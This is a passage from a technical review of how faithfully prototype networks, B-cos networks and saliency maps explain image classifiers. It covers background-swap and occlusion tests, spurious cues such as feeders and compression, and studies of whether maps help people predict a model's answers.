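where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same class, so they can show users where the prototype came from. A user sees a patch of the new photograph next to a patch of the training picture, and reads the pair as "this looks like that".

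The similarity scores and weights determine the logit, so this part of the explanation needs no further proof. The patches still do, because ProtoPNet finds them in a step that the classification doesn't use. It enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. This step is itself a saliency method, and it assumes that the numbers in a cell describe the pixels underneath it.

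### What goes into one cell

Each cell lies over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but it can draw on a much larger area. A 3 by 3 filter takes in three pixels across, and a second filter on top of it takes in five. Whenever the network halves the grid, each later filter widens the area by twice as much as before. For VGG-19, one of the networks Chen and colleagues used, the total width is

$$1+2\,(2\cdot1+2\cdot2+4\cdot4+4\cdot8+4\cdot16)+(1+2+4+8+16)=268$$

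pixels, where the first bracket counts the filters and the second the halvings. This is wider than the photograph, so the cell in the middle can depend on every pixel.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether the enlarged grid highlights the right pixels. They compared it with SmoothGrad maps multiplied by the image and with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the network. They also tested ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. For each method, they deleted up to 2% of the photograph, starting with the most salient pixels, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. The table gives the average share that remained for patches of test pictures. A lower share is better because it means the deleted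 pixels mattered more to the score.

| Network and dataset | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad times image | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, CUB (cropped to the bird) | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet, Stanford Cars | 88% | 71% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, Stanford Cars | 91% | 84% | 71% |

*Networks in this table use a ResNet-50.*

Deleting the pixels that ProtoTree's standard display highlights hardly changes the score. Some of PRP's advantage may come from the texture of its maps, as in other deletion tests, but Xu-Darme and colleagues reduced this risk by smoothing the maps and deleting only a small part of the picture.

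The wrong display can also make a network look biased. On CUB, 51.9% of the test patches that ProtoTree displayed seemed to miss the bird, meaning that less than 5% of the highlighted pixels lay on it. With PRP, only 0.5% did. Someone using the standard display would conclude that the network often compares background branches. This correction depends on PRP being accurate, which the deletion results support but don't prove. A display can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise patches hid a network's reliance on a cue such as a watermark.

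ProtoPNet was supposed to make saliency methods unnecessary, but it needs one to display its explanation. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adopts PRP for this reason and notes that two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, also used simple enlargement. *ProtoMask* (2025) tries to reduce the problem by restricting each prototype to one segmented part, such as the head. When a ProtoPNet map spreads over much of the picture, researchers can't tell whether the saliency method is imprecise or the prototype is itself diffuse.

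### Matches for reasons people can't see

Even a correctly placed patch doesn't show why the network scored it as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) examines this with two experiments on CUB.

In the first, they added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They chose the noise to make a prototype match a different place, for example to make a head prototype match the bird's stomach better than its head. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if at least one prototype moved. This worked for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

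This shows that a similarity score can be high without any visible resemblance. It doesn't show that prototypes match for strange reasons in normal photographs, because carefully designed noise can fool almost any ordinary network. Training on such noise lowered the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy also fell, from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%.

The second experiment is closer to something that could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training pictures as low-quality JPEG files, as if those pictures had come from a different source. The networks then classified 80% to 82% of test pictures correctly when pictures of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when no pictures were. That is not far above the roughly 40% expected if the networks had used compression to divide the species into two groups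 and then misclassified every uncompressed picture from the compressed group.

The explanations did not reveal this. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues show, the network matched sensible-looking parts of the compressed bird with sensible-looking prototypes. The similarity scores dropped when the compression was removed, but a user who saw only the compressed pictures would have had no reason to suspect a problem. This particular problem is easy to reduce. When Hoffmann and colleagues randomly compressed pictures of all species during training, accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 76% and 78%, and the scores became less erratic, though the problem did not disappear.

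*Birds look like cars* (2025) gives a more extreme example. The researchers manipulated a ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, to classify bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with pieces of cars. A user would notice a wing matched to a headlight, but the researchers warn that when the prototypes are birds, people may see a resemblance because they expect one.

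### Changing the pixels outside the box

If the box shows everything that a similarity score depends on, changing the rest of the picture should not change the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test picture, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew its box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, searching for the change that would lower the score the most. TesNet, another part-prototype network, measures similarity differently.

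| Network | Dataset | Fall in the top prototype's score | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CUB | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Stanford Cars | 28.4% | 88.1% → 78.1% |
| ProtoTree | CUB | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| TesNet | CUB | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet | Stanford Cars | 1.8% | 91.8% → 86.6% |
| ProtoPNet with the repair | CUB | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| ProtoPNet with the repair | Stanford Cars | 1.3% | 88.0% → 86.4% |

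The fall in the score is more informative than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy can fall even if every box is correct, because the altered area may contain the boxes of other prototypes that the network also uses. This may be why ProtoTree loses 12 points of accuracy while its top score hardly changes. Because the test looks for the most harmful change, it shows that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not how much they usually do.

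To repair the networks, Sacha and colleagues pass each training picture through twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's highlighted area masked, and penalize any difference between the two similarity maps. They also hide random rectangles in the training pictures. The similarity scores then depend much less on the surroundings, at least under this attack. The second pass makes training about 40% slower, but the repaired networks are as accurate as the originals on unaltered pictures. The repair doesn't address the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found, because compression marks lie inside the highlighted area as well as outside it.

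### Prototypes in vision transformers

Newer part-prototype networks often use vision transformers, whose attention layers mix information between patches. Some researchers still claim that such networks' explanations are faithful by design. For example, *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) matches prototypes with the patches of a frozen vision transformer and describes its explanations as "faithful, natively transparent".

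Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much such networks depend on this mixing. They ran each region named in an explanation through the transformer with all other patches removed from the sequence, then classified the picture from the results. They also retrained the last layers under these conditions. The table shows accuracy for the original network, for isolated regions, and for isolated regions after retraining.

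| Network | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% → 42.6% → 54.3% | 90.8% → 42.8% → 60.0% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% → 35.7% → 43.1% | 90.8% → 40.4% → 52.0% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% → 0.7% → 15.4% | 90.2% → 0.6% → 21.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% → 55.9% → 85.1% | 85.6% → 30.8% → 88.1% |

On Oxford-IIIT Pet, ProtoPNet went from 93.3% to 69.9% after retraining and ProtoViT from 92.6% to 12.0%.

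The first drop exaggerates the problem, because these transformers had never processed isolated regions. Retraining removes that objection but produces a different network, as it does in ROAR. PDiscoFormer's recovery shows that its regions contain nearly enough information to identify the bird, though the original network may have taken much of its evidence from elsewhere. ProtoViT's regions clearly don't contain enough, since the retrained network can identify only 15% of the birds from the patches in its explanation.

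Tomczyk and colleagues also erased a region from the photograph and checked how much evidence the network still credited to it:

$$\text{retained}=\frac{\sum_n|e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n|e_n(x)|}$$

Here $e_n(x)$ is the evidence credited to region $n$ in the whole image, and $x_{-n}$ is the image with that region replaced by a mean colour. After the replacement, ProtoPNet retained 83.7% of the evidence, ProtoViT 82.5% and PDiscoFormer 66.0%. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence credited to a region comes from the rest of the image.

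For ProtoViT, another result suggests a different explanation. Erasing everything except the region changed its evidence by only 9.8%. A score that barely changes when either the region or its surroundings are erased may consist largely of a constant that no pixels affect. Only the small remainder would then distinguish species. The isolation test still shows that this remainder depends on the surroundings, but the 82.5% shouldn't be read as the share of evidence that comes from them.

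IsoPartFormer divides the object into six parts and encodes each one separately. Its logit is the sum of the scores for each part and each pair of parts. Encoding the parts separately lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same network with full attention. The version with the largest transformer reached 91.9% accuracy on CUB, 93.3% on Cars and 96.3% on Pet.

On 200 CUB pictures, the contributions that IsoPartFormer assigned to its parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing them. No competitor exceeded 0.34. The design makes a high correlation likely, since removing one part can't change another part's features, but the gap is still large.

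The guarantee has two gaps. First, IsoPartFormer finds the parts by segmenting the whole picture and weights each part by its share of the object's area, so a change outside a part could still alter its contribution by moving its boundary or changing the size of the object. Second, isolating the parts doesn't show what the network uses within each one. If the network recognized the wing by compression marks, the explanation would correctly attribute the decision to the wing without showing that the network relied on the marks.

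### Maps that add up exactly

B-cos networks explain themselves in a different way, without parts or prototypes. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced them with a new basic unit. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results. A B-cos unit keeps its weights at length 1 and reduces the result when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=|\cos\theta|^{B-1}\,w^{\top}x$$

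where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $w$. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger $B$ it is no longer linear, so the network can do without a separate activation function such as ReLU, as *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) points out.

For a particular picture, the cosine is just a number, so each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. A layer is then a matrix, and a stack of layers is a product of matrices:

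$$f(x)=W_L(a_{L-1})\cdots W_2(a_1)\,W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x,\qquad f_c(x)=\sum_i W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$$

Here $a_l$ is the output of layer $l$. Each term $W_{ci}(x)x_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the logit of class $c$, and a B-cos map displays these contributions. They add up exactly to the logit because the second equation is the matrix multiplication written out. *FaCT* (2025), which uses B-cos units to explain networks through concepts, says that such explanations "faithfully reproduce the output logits".

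"Faithful" in that sense is narrower than being able to predict what happens when the picture changes. The matrix depends on the picture, so changing one pixel also changes the weights of the others. Suppose a unit with $B=2$ has two inputs, 3 from a wing and 4 from a branch, with weights of 1 and 0. The input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is $0.6\times3=1.8$. The map assigns 1.8 to the wing and 0 to the branch, which sum exactly to the output.

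Removing the branch makes the inputs and weights point in the same direction, so the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The branch had been lowering the output, but the map gave it no score. The map is also wrong about small changes, because slightly increasing the branch's input would lower the output. DAVE has the same weakness because it also treats the weights as fixed.

In a network made only of these units, a B-cos map does correctly predict the effect of one change, multiplying all inputs by the same positive number, though people rarely use a map for that. This scaling leaves every angle the same, so the matrix stays fixed and every contribution changes in proportion. In the example, halving both inputs halves the output to 0.9.

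B-cos networks are also not the only ones that give an exact sum. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to graphs, notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way. The resulting weights don't generally resemble the input in ReLU networks, whereas B-cos training encourages them to. A B-cos unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its inputs, so training a network to give the right class a high logit pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. *COMIX* (2025) calls the behaviour of the collapsed network "fully interpretable". Aligning the weights with the input gives them a clearer meaning, but it also makes the maps more plausible because they look more like the object.

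The B-cos design may reduce accuracy on fine-grained datasets. In the comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues, a B-cos vision transformer reached 75.1% on CUB, 72.7% on Cars and 90.8% on Pet, well below IsoPartFormer on all three. The two networks differ in more than their basic units, so B-cos units may not account for the whole gap.

Tomczyk and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that contributions can add up exactly to the logit without matching the effects of removing parts. They built several versions of their network, all with this exact sum. In the isolated version, the rank correlation between the contributions and the effects of removing parts was 0.90. When they fine-tuned the network with full attention instead, the correlation fell to 0.31, while accuracy on CUB rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.6%.

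## How can one test directly what a classifier relies on?

The problem with scores that add up exactly also affects methods other than IsoPartFormer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about how a network responds to changes.

### Why the scores can miss the answer

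The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, as with Integrated Gradients. The baseline $\mu$ can also be a set of images, such as the training data that SHAP usually uses, and the output is then averaged over the set:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

When the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, linearity requires each pixel to get the score its own function would give it.

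The table shows four invented networks. Each has a single input, the brightness of one pixel, which is currently 0.6. The baseline is black, or 0. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal $f(0.6)-f(0)$, whatever the slope at 0.6.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Output at 0.7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
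| C | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Slightly brightening the pixel raises the output of A, leaves the output of B unchanged and lowers the output of C, yet all three get a score of 1. D behaves exactly like A around 0.6 but gets a score of 0. Linearity extends the problem to whole pictures. If a network depends on one pixel and ignores the rest, that pixel must get the same score as in the one-input case.

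Suppose someone has a rule for deciding from a map whether small changes to a pixel affect the output. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a real effect, and its specificity is its chance of correctly finding none. Both refer to the network on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every such rule

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 50% on both measures, and always answering "yes" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so no rule based on the map beats guessing. No such rule beats guessing at whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output, either.

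The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes in question, as a black image normally does. It also requires the set of possible networks to include ones that combine any given behaviour near the picture with simple bends elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The theorem doesn't apply to the input gradient, Grad-CAM or RISE, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the input gradient correctly detects the effect of sufficiently small changes. For a linear network, the scores of Integrated Gradients and SHAP do reveal the effect of each input. The theorem is also limited to what one can infer from the map of a single picture. It covers every network that an architecture could represent, but training might favour networks whose maps are more informative.

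To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets, including three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the maps predicted the direction and size of the effect. On the image datasets, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. This result counts less against a map of a bird, because people use such maps to learn about larger features such as beaks and branches, and a single pixel rarely matters much. The theorem, however, also extends to groups of pixels.

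Even a map that is right about one network may be wrong about another that does the same job. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pretrained image networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images are. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a small predictor on top of it, ten times with different random starts. Several of these models reached about 80% of the accuracy that the noise in the ratings allows.

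Excluding two VGG networks that had mostly learned to judge image quality, maps from the same architecture usually agreed across the ten runs, but maps of the same images from different architectures generally agreed only weakly. The architectures may use different cues, as Trędowicz and colleagues suggested for two ImageNet networks, so this disagreement doesn't show that the maps are wrong. It does make a map from one successful network poor evidence of what another network uses, or of what people use.

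### Putting the question to the network

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on many altered inputs. They work out how well this does for one question: does changing an input by up to $\delta$ ever move the output by at least $\varepsilon$? Their test tries $n$ random changes and answers "yes" if any of them moves the output that far. It never gives a false alarm, and in the worst case it detects a real effect with probability

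$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope the output can have. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can all change at once, the same standard takes roughly 20,000 tries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

A 224 by 224 image has over 50,000 pixels, so nobody can test every combination of them. One has to ask a narrower question, such as whether covering a bird's beak changes the predicted species. Answering that takes only one extra run of the classifier per photograph, and the question is also closer to what a birdwatcher wants to know.

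### A test for bird classifiers

The outlines and part positions in CUB-200-2011 make such a test possible. One could proceed as follows:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the unaltered test photographs.
2. Cut out each bird along its outline and fill the hole with inpainting, which generates plausible scenery. This produces a collection of empty backgrounds.
3. Paste each bird onto the empty background of another photograph of its own species.
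4. Paste each bird onto the empty background of a different species.
5. In the original photographs, cover a square around the beak.
6. In fresh copies, cover a square of the same size at a random place on the bird.
7. Compare the accuracy in step 4 with step 3, and the accuracy in step 5 with step 6.

Step 3 is needed because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used this control on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. A ResNet-50 put 96.2% of the unaltered pictures in the right group. Its accuracy was 82.3% when the new background came from the same group and 76.3% when it came from a random one. The fair estimate of the background's effect is the difference between those last two figures, 6 percentage points. Comparing random backgrounds with unaltered pictures would put it at 20, because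 that difference includes the effect of cutting and pasting.

The table gives invented results for two bird classifiers, each tested on 1,000 photographs.

| Version of the photographs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88% | 88% |
| Background from the same species | 85% | 85% |
| Background from a different species | 83% | 52% |
| Beak covered | 70% | 84% |
| Random square on the bird covered | 84% | 85% |

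Here, "it looks at the bird" means that accuracy falls by no more than 5 points when a different species' background replaces one from the same species. Network B's accuracy falls by 33 points, which refutes the claim even if all its saliency maps are red on the bird. The network still uses the bird, since one that used only the background would hardly ever be right when the background came from a different species.

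Network A passes because its accuracy falls by 2 points, within the limit of 5, but the background may still affect it. Suppose changing the background turns 40 correct answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into correct ones. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60}$, or about 8. A difference of 20 is more than twice that, so the effect is probably real but small. The tester should therefore choose the 5-point limit before seeing the results.

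Network A loses 14 more points when the beak is covered than when a random square is covered, so it depends on the beak more than on most of the bird. For network B the difference is 1 point. This refutes the claim that B needs the beak, but B might still use the beak and rely on another part, such as the wing, when the beak is covered. One could test this by comparing copies of the images with both parts covered to copies with only the wing covered.

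Covering squares of an image also makes it look unnatural, as filling in removed regions does. This problem is less serious for a network trained on pictures with random rectangles erased, a step in several current training recipes. The same background test can be run on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which comes with outlines of the animals, but on Stanford Cars someone would first have to outline the cars.

### Current models still use the background

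Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ran the largest recent version of the background test, on 35 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They made 1,137 empty backgrounds from ImageNet photographs and cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes to paste onto them. They measured how different each pasted object was from the original one, rather than only comparing matching and mismatched backgrounds.

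Their measure uses the weights in the last layer of a trained classifier. Each class $i$ has a list of weights $u_i$ there, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

averaged, after rescaling, over ten classifiers. A hen on a background that originally showed another bird is a small mismatch, and a hen where a television stood is a large one.

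Accuracy fell steadily for all 35 networks as the object and scene became less related in meaning, dropping 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairs. CLIP followed the same trend, so learning from captions doesn't remove the dependence on the scene. All the pictures were composites, so cutting and pasting alone can't explain the trend. It also persisted after adjustments for the object's size and position and for visible seams. But some objects may match a scene's lighting or sharpness better than others, and Bersch and colleagues could not fully separate this from the difference in meaning.

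The trend also depends on how one measures distance. Distances based on three image networks trained without labels reproduced the decline, while distances based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's text encoder gave differently shaped curves. With some backgrounds, mostly human-made scenes, recognition became easier as the mismatch grew.

They also tested six of the networks on the empty backgrounds. The networks identified the missing object correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. With the background removed instead, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. These networks therefore rely mainly on the object, but the background also improves their accuracy.

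Bersch and colleagues checked which class each image patch supported inside a vision transformer, using 75,000 composites. In some pictures, many patches supported the right class, but the network still gave the wrong answer. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among its top five. A simple rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the runner-up, based partly on how tightly the supporting patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although they chose the rule's thresholds on the same pictures. In such cases, a map of patch evidence could highlight the object without showing why the network got it wrong.

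Models that answer questions about pictures depend on context too. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked five such models whether a particular object was in a photograph. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a street for a fire hydrant. The researchers used an object detector to find the photographs where each cue was most and least evident, and kept the cue that made the biggest difference to the answers.

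The experiments used 100 ImageNet classes, everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and Hard ImageNet, a 2022 selection of ImageNet photographs whose objects tend to appear with strong contextual cues. The table compares photographs with and without the chosen cue.

| Model | Object recognized, Hard ImageNet | Object recognized, ImageNet | Absent object reported, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
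| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 98.0% with cue, 88.2% without | 97.0%, 83.3% | 18.8%, 1.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3%, 93.4% | 98.4%, 91.7% | 12.1%, 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 93.1%, 78.1% | 90.6%, 72.9% | 9.0%, 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 96.0%, 82.8% | 93.0%, 77.3% | 18.4%, 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0%, 82.4% | 95.7%, 83.8% | 5.2%, 0.2% |

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest of the five. All five are fairly small, so the results don't show how the largest current models would perform. Readers also can't use the table to rank the models, because the chosen cue is different for each model.

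Choosing the largest of many gaps makes the average gap look bigger than it is, but Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that they were not just noise. They also didn't alter the photographs, so other differences between the images could account for some of the misses. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or darker than one on a street. Such differences in the object can't explain the last column, where the object is absent from all the photographs.

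In another experiment, they deleted the image patches containing the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of Hard ImageNet photographs with strong cues and 37.2% of those with weak ones, but in only 6.6% of blank images. The missing patches may have revealed the object's shape, so the surroundings may not explain all of the 50.2%. Prompts warning the models about the misleading cues didn't reliably help. Simple classifiers trained only on the output of an image encoder depended on the cues to a similar degree, so the problem doesn't start in the language part of the model.

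The 2020 figures look similar to these results. Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points between same-group and random backgrounds for networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on their nine groups. They also reported that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified with the right choice of background. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts even if only one of many backgrounds causes an error. Among the networks they tested, the more accurate ones tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed.

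### Birds in the wrong habitat

For fine-grained classes, the best-known test images are Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of CUB-200-2011 and pasting them onto photographs of land or water. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) used them to test classifiers trained to name all 200 CUB species. The paper also tested each network after a separate program had found the bird and blanked out the background. The table shows accuracy for networks in which only the last layer was trained on birds, using ordinary CUB photographs.

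| Network | CUB | CUB, background blanked | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, background blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.0% | 77.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B | 89.2% | 87.7% | 76.7% | 83.0% |
| ViT-L | 89.8% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 85.6% |

ConvNeXt-B's accuracy drops 22 points when the birds are pasted onto new backgrounds, but the change of background probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With the backgrounds blanked out, the CUB and Waterbirds pictures should show the same birds, yet accuracy is still 9 points lower on Waterbirds. The likely causes are damage from the original cutting and pasting and errors by the program that finds the bird. A version with backgrounds taken from pictures of the same species would have helped measure the damage, but there isn't one.

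In an experiment directly relevant to saliency maps that highlight the bird, Aniraj and colleagues trained all the layers of ViT-B in three versions. The first used no masking. The second used "late masking", which let the network process the whole photograph and then deleted the final features everywhere except on the bird. The third used "early masking", which removed the background from the photograph before the network processed it.

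| Training and testing | CUB | Waterbirds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 68.4% | 21.0 points |
| Late masking | 90.7% | 74.8% | 15.9 points |
| Early masking | 91.4% | 88.8% | 2.6 points |

A Grad-CAM map made from the late-masked features would lie entirely on the bird, because the mask removes all the others. But the network still loses 16 points when the background changes. With early masking it loses fewer than 3, so damage to the cut-out birds can explain only a small part of the 16-point loss. The attention layers must have mixed background information into the bird's features before the mask was applied. A map lying entirely on the bird would therefore mislead readers about what this network's answer depends on.

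Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. Training all the layers of ViT-B instead of only the last one barely changed its accuracy on CUB (89.4% instead of 89.2%) but lowered its accuracy on Waterbirds by 8 points. The same change improved ConvNeXt-B by 10 points, so training more layers doesn't always reduce accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Finding the cues to test

A background swap tests everything around the bird at once. For most other tests, someone must first suggest a particular cue, and saliency maps can help with this. Singla and Feizi (*Salient ImageNet*, 2021) started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image changes designed to mislead it. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five internal features that contributed most to the class's logit and made heatmaps of where each feature responded. Five online workers then judged whether each feature marked the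 main object, a separate object or the background.

By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, meaning they marked something other than the object itself. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them.

Singla and Feizi used the heatmaps only to find candidate regions. To test whether a network relied on them, they added noise to these regions and measured the loss of accuracy. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any of the regions on the duck lowered it by less than 5%. But noise is an artificial change, and a large noisy region may lower accuracy more than a small one, whatever it contains. Covering a region of equal size elsewhere would be a useful control too.

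In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) look for real, unedited photographs that contain the cue but not the object. If a network labels a photograph of an empty bird feeder "hummingbird", the feeder and its surroundings are enough to produce that label, and the result can't be an artifact of editing.

To find candidates, they split each class's logit into a constant and a sum of components $\alpha_l$, each of which captures one way in which the training pictures of that class vary:

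$$f_k(x)=\sum_l\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

A person then examined the ten most promising components for each class, using the training pictures that activated them most, Grad-CAM maps and a computer-generated image designed to strengthen the component. A component counted as spurious only if all three pointed to something other than the object. Checking all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

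The researchers searched a collection of 9 million photographs for pictures showing each cue without its object, and added photographs from Flickr where necessary. Four ImageNet networks labelled feeders and red flowers "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They gave the label "hummingbird" even to some pictures of bees sitting on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%.

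Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of these cues into a test set with 75 photographs each. For a class such as hummingbird, they measured the chance that a network gives a real hummingbird picture a higher probability of "hummingbird" than a picture with only the cue. A network's score is the average of this chance over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger set with about 21,000 classes. For the network used in the search, setting the positive contributions of the spurious components to zero raised the score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is further evidence that those components were causing the mistakes.

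The photographs can't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers selected pictures that at least two of four networks had already got wrong. The photographs show that a feeder alone is enough for the network to answer "hummingbird", but not that the network ignores the bird when there is one. Swapping the background or covering the bird would test that.

Searches of this kind miss some cues. The Salient ImageNet search did not find the feeder for hummingbirds, the graffiti for freight cars or the leaves for koalas. The two projects used different networks and criteria, so neither list is complete, and a class with no listed cue may still have one. Heatmaps can also be ambiguous. One in *Salient ImageNet* covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only a picture altered to strengthen the feature showed that the feature responded to the wires. Other cues, such as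 the JPEG compression that misled ProtoPNet, have no location that a map could mark. Swapping the background would not remove the compression either, because its marks stay on the cut-out bird.

Anyone who uses saliency maps to choose a cue should test it on different photographs from the ones that suggested it. Otherwise the test will favour cues that mattered in the first set by chance. If the maps of 50 buntings keep marking a twig, for example, researchers can remove the twigs from 500 other photographs, remove equally large pieces of background from separate copies of those photographs, and count how many of the classifier's labels change in each set.

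## Do saliency maps help people predict what a model will do?

If saliency maps show how a classifier decides, people who have studied a few of its maps should predict its answers for new photographs better than people who have seen only photographs and answers. They should also be better at spotting its mistakes.

A map can also make people trust a classifier more without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose people without maps accept 70% of a classifier's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, while a second group, with maps, accepts 80% and 50%. If half the answers are right, both groups judge 65% of the answers correctly. If the second group had accepted only 30% of the wrong answers, it would have judged 75% correctly.

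Surveys of people's opinions about saliency maps measure only how persuasive the maps are. In *AIM* (2025), people chose the maps from the paper's own method in 70.7% of evaluations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Neither question has a right answer that can be checked against the network.

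### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the attention checks. Each person worked on one of three tasks. In one, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a network separated two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. The last used a ResNet-50 and two ImageNet classes that it often confused, the kit fox and the red fox. The procedure was the same each time:

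1. Participants study five pictures with the network's answers. Some also see saliency maps, all from one method. A baseline group sees no maps, and a control group sees maps of whatever stands out to the eye, computed without the network.
2. They predict the network's answers for seven new pictures, without maps.
3. They repeat both steps twice with other pictures.

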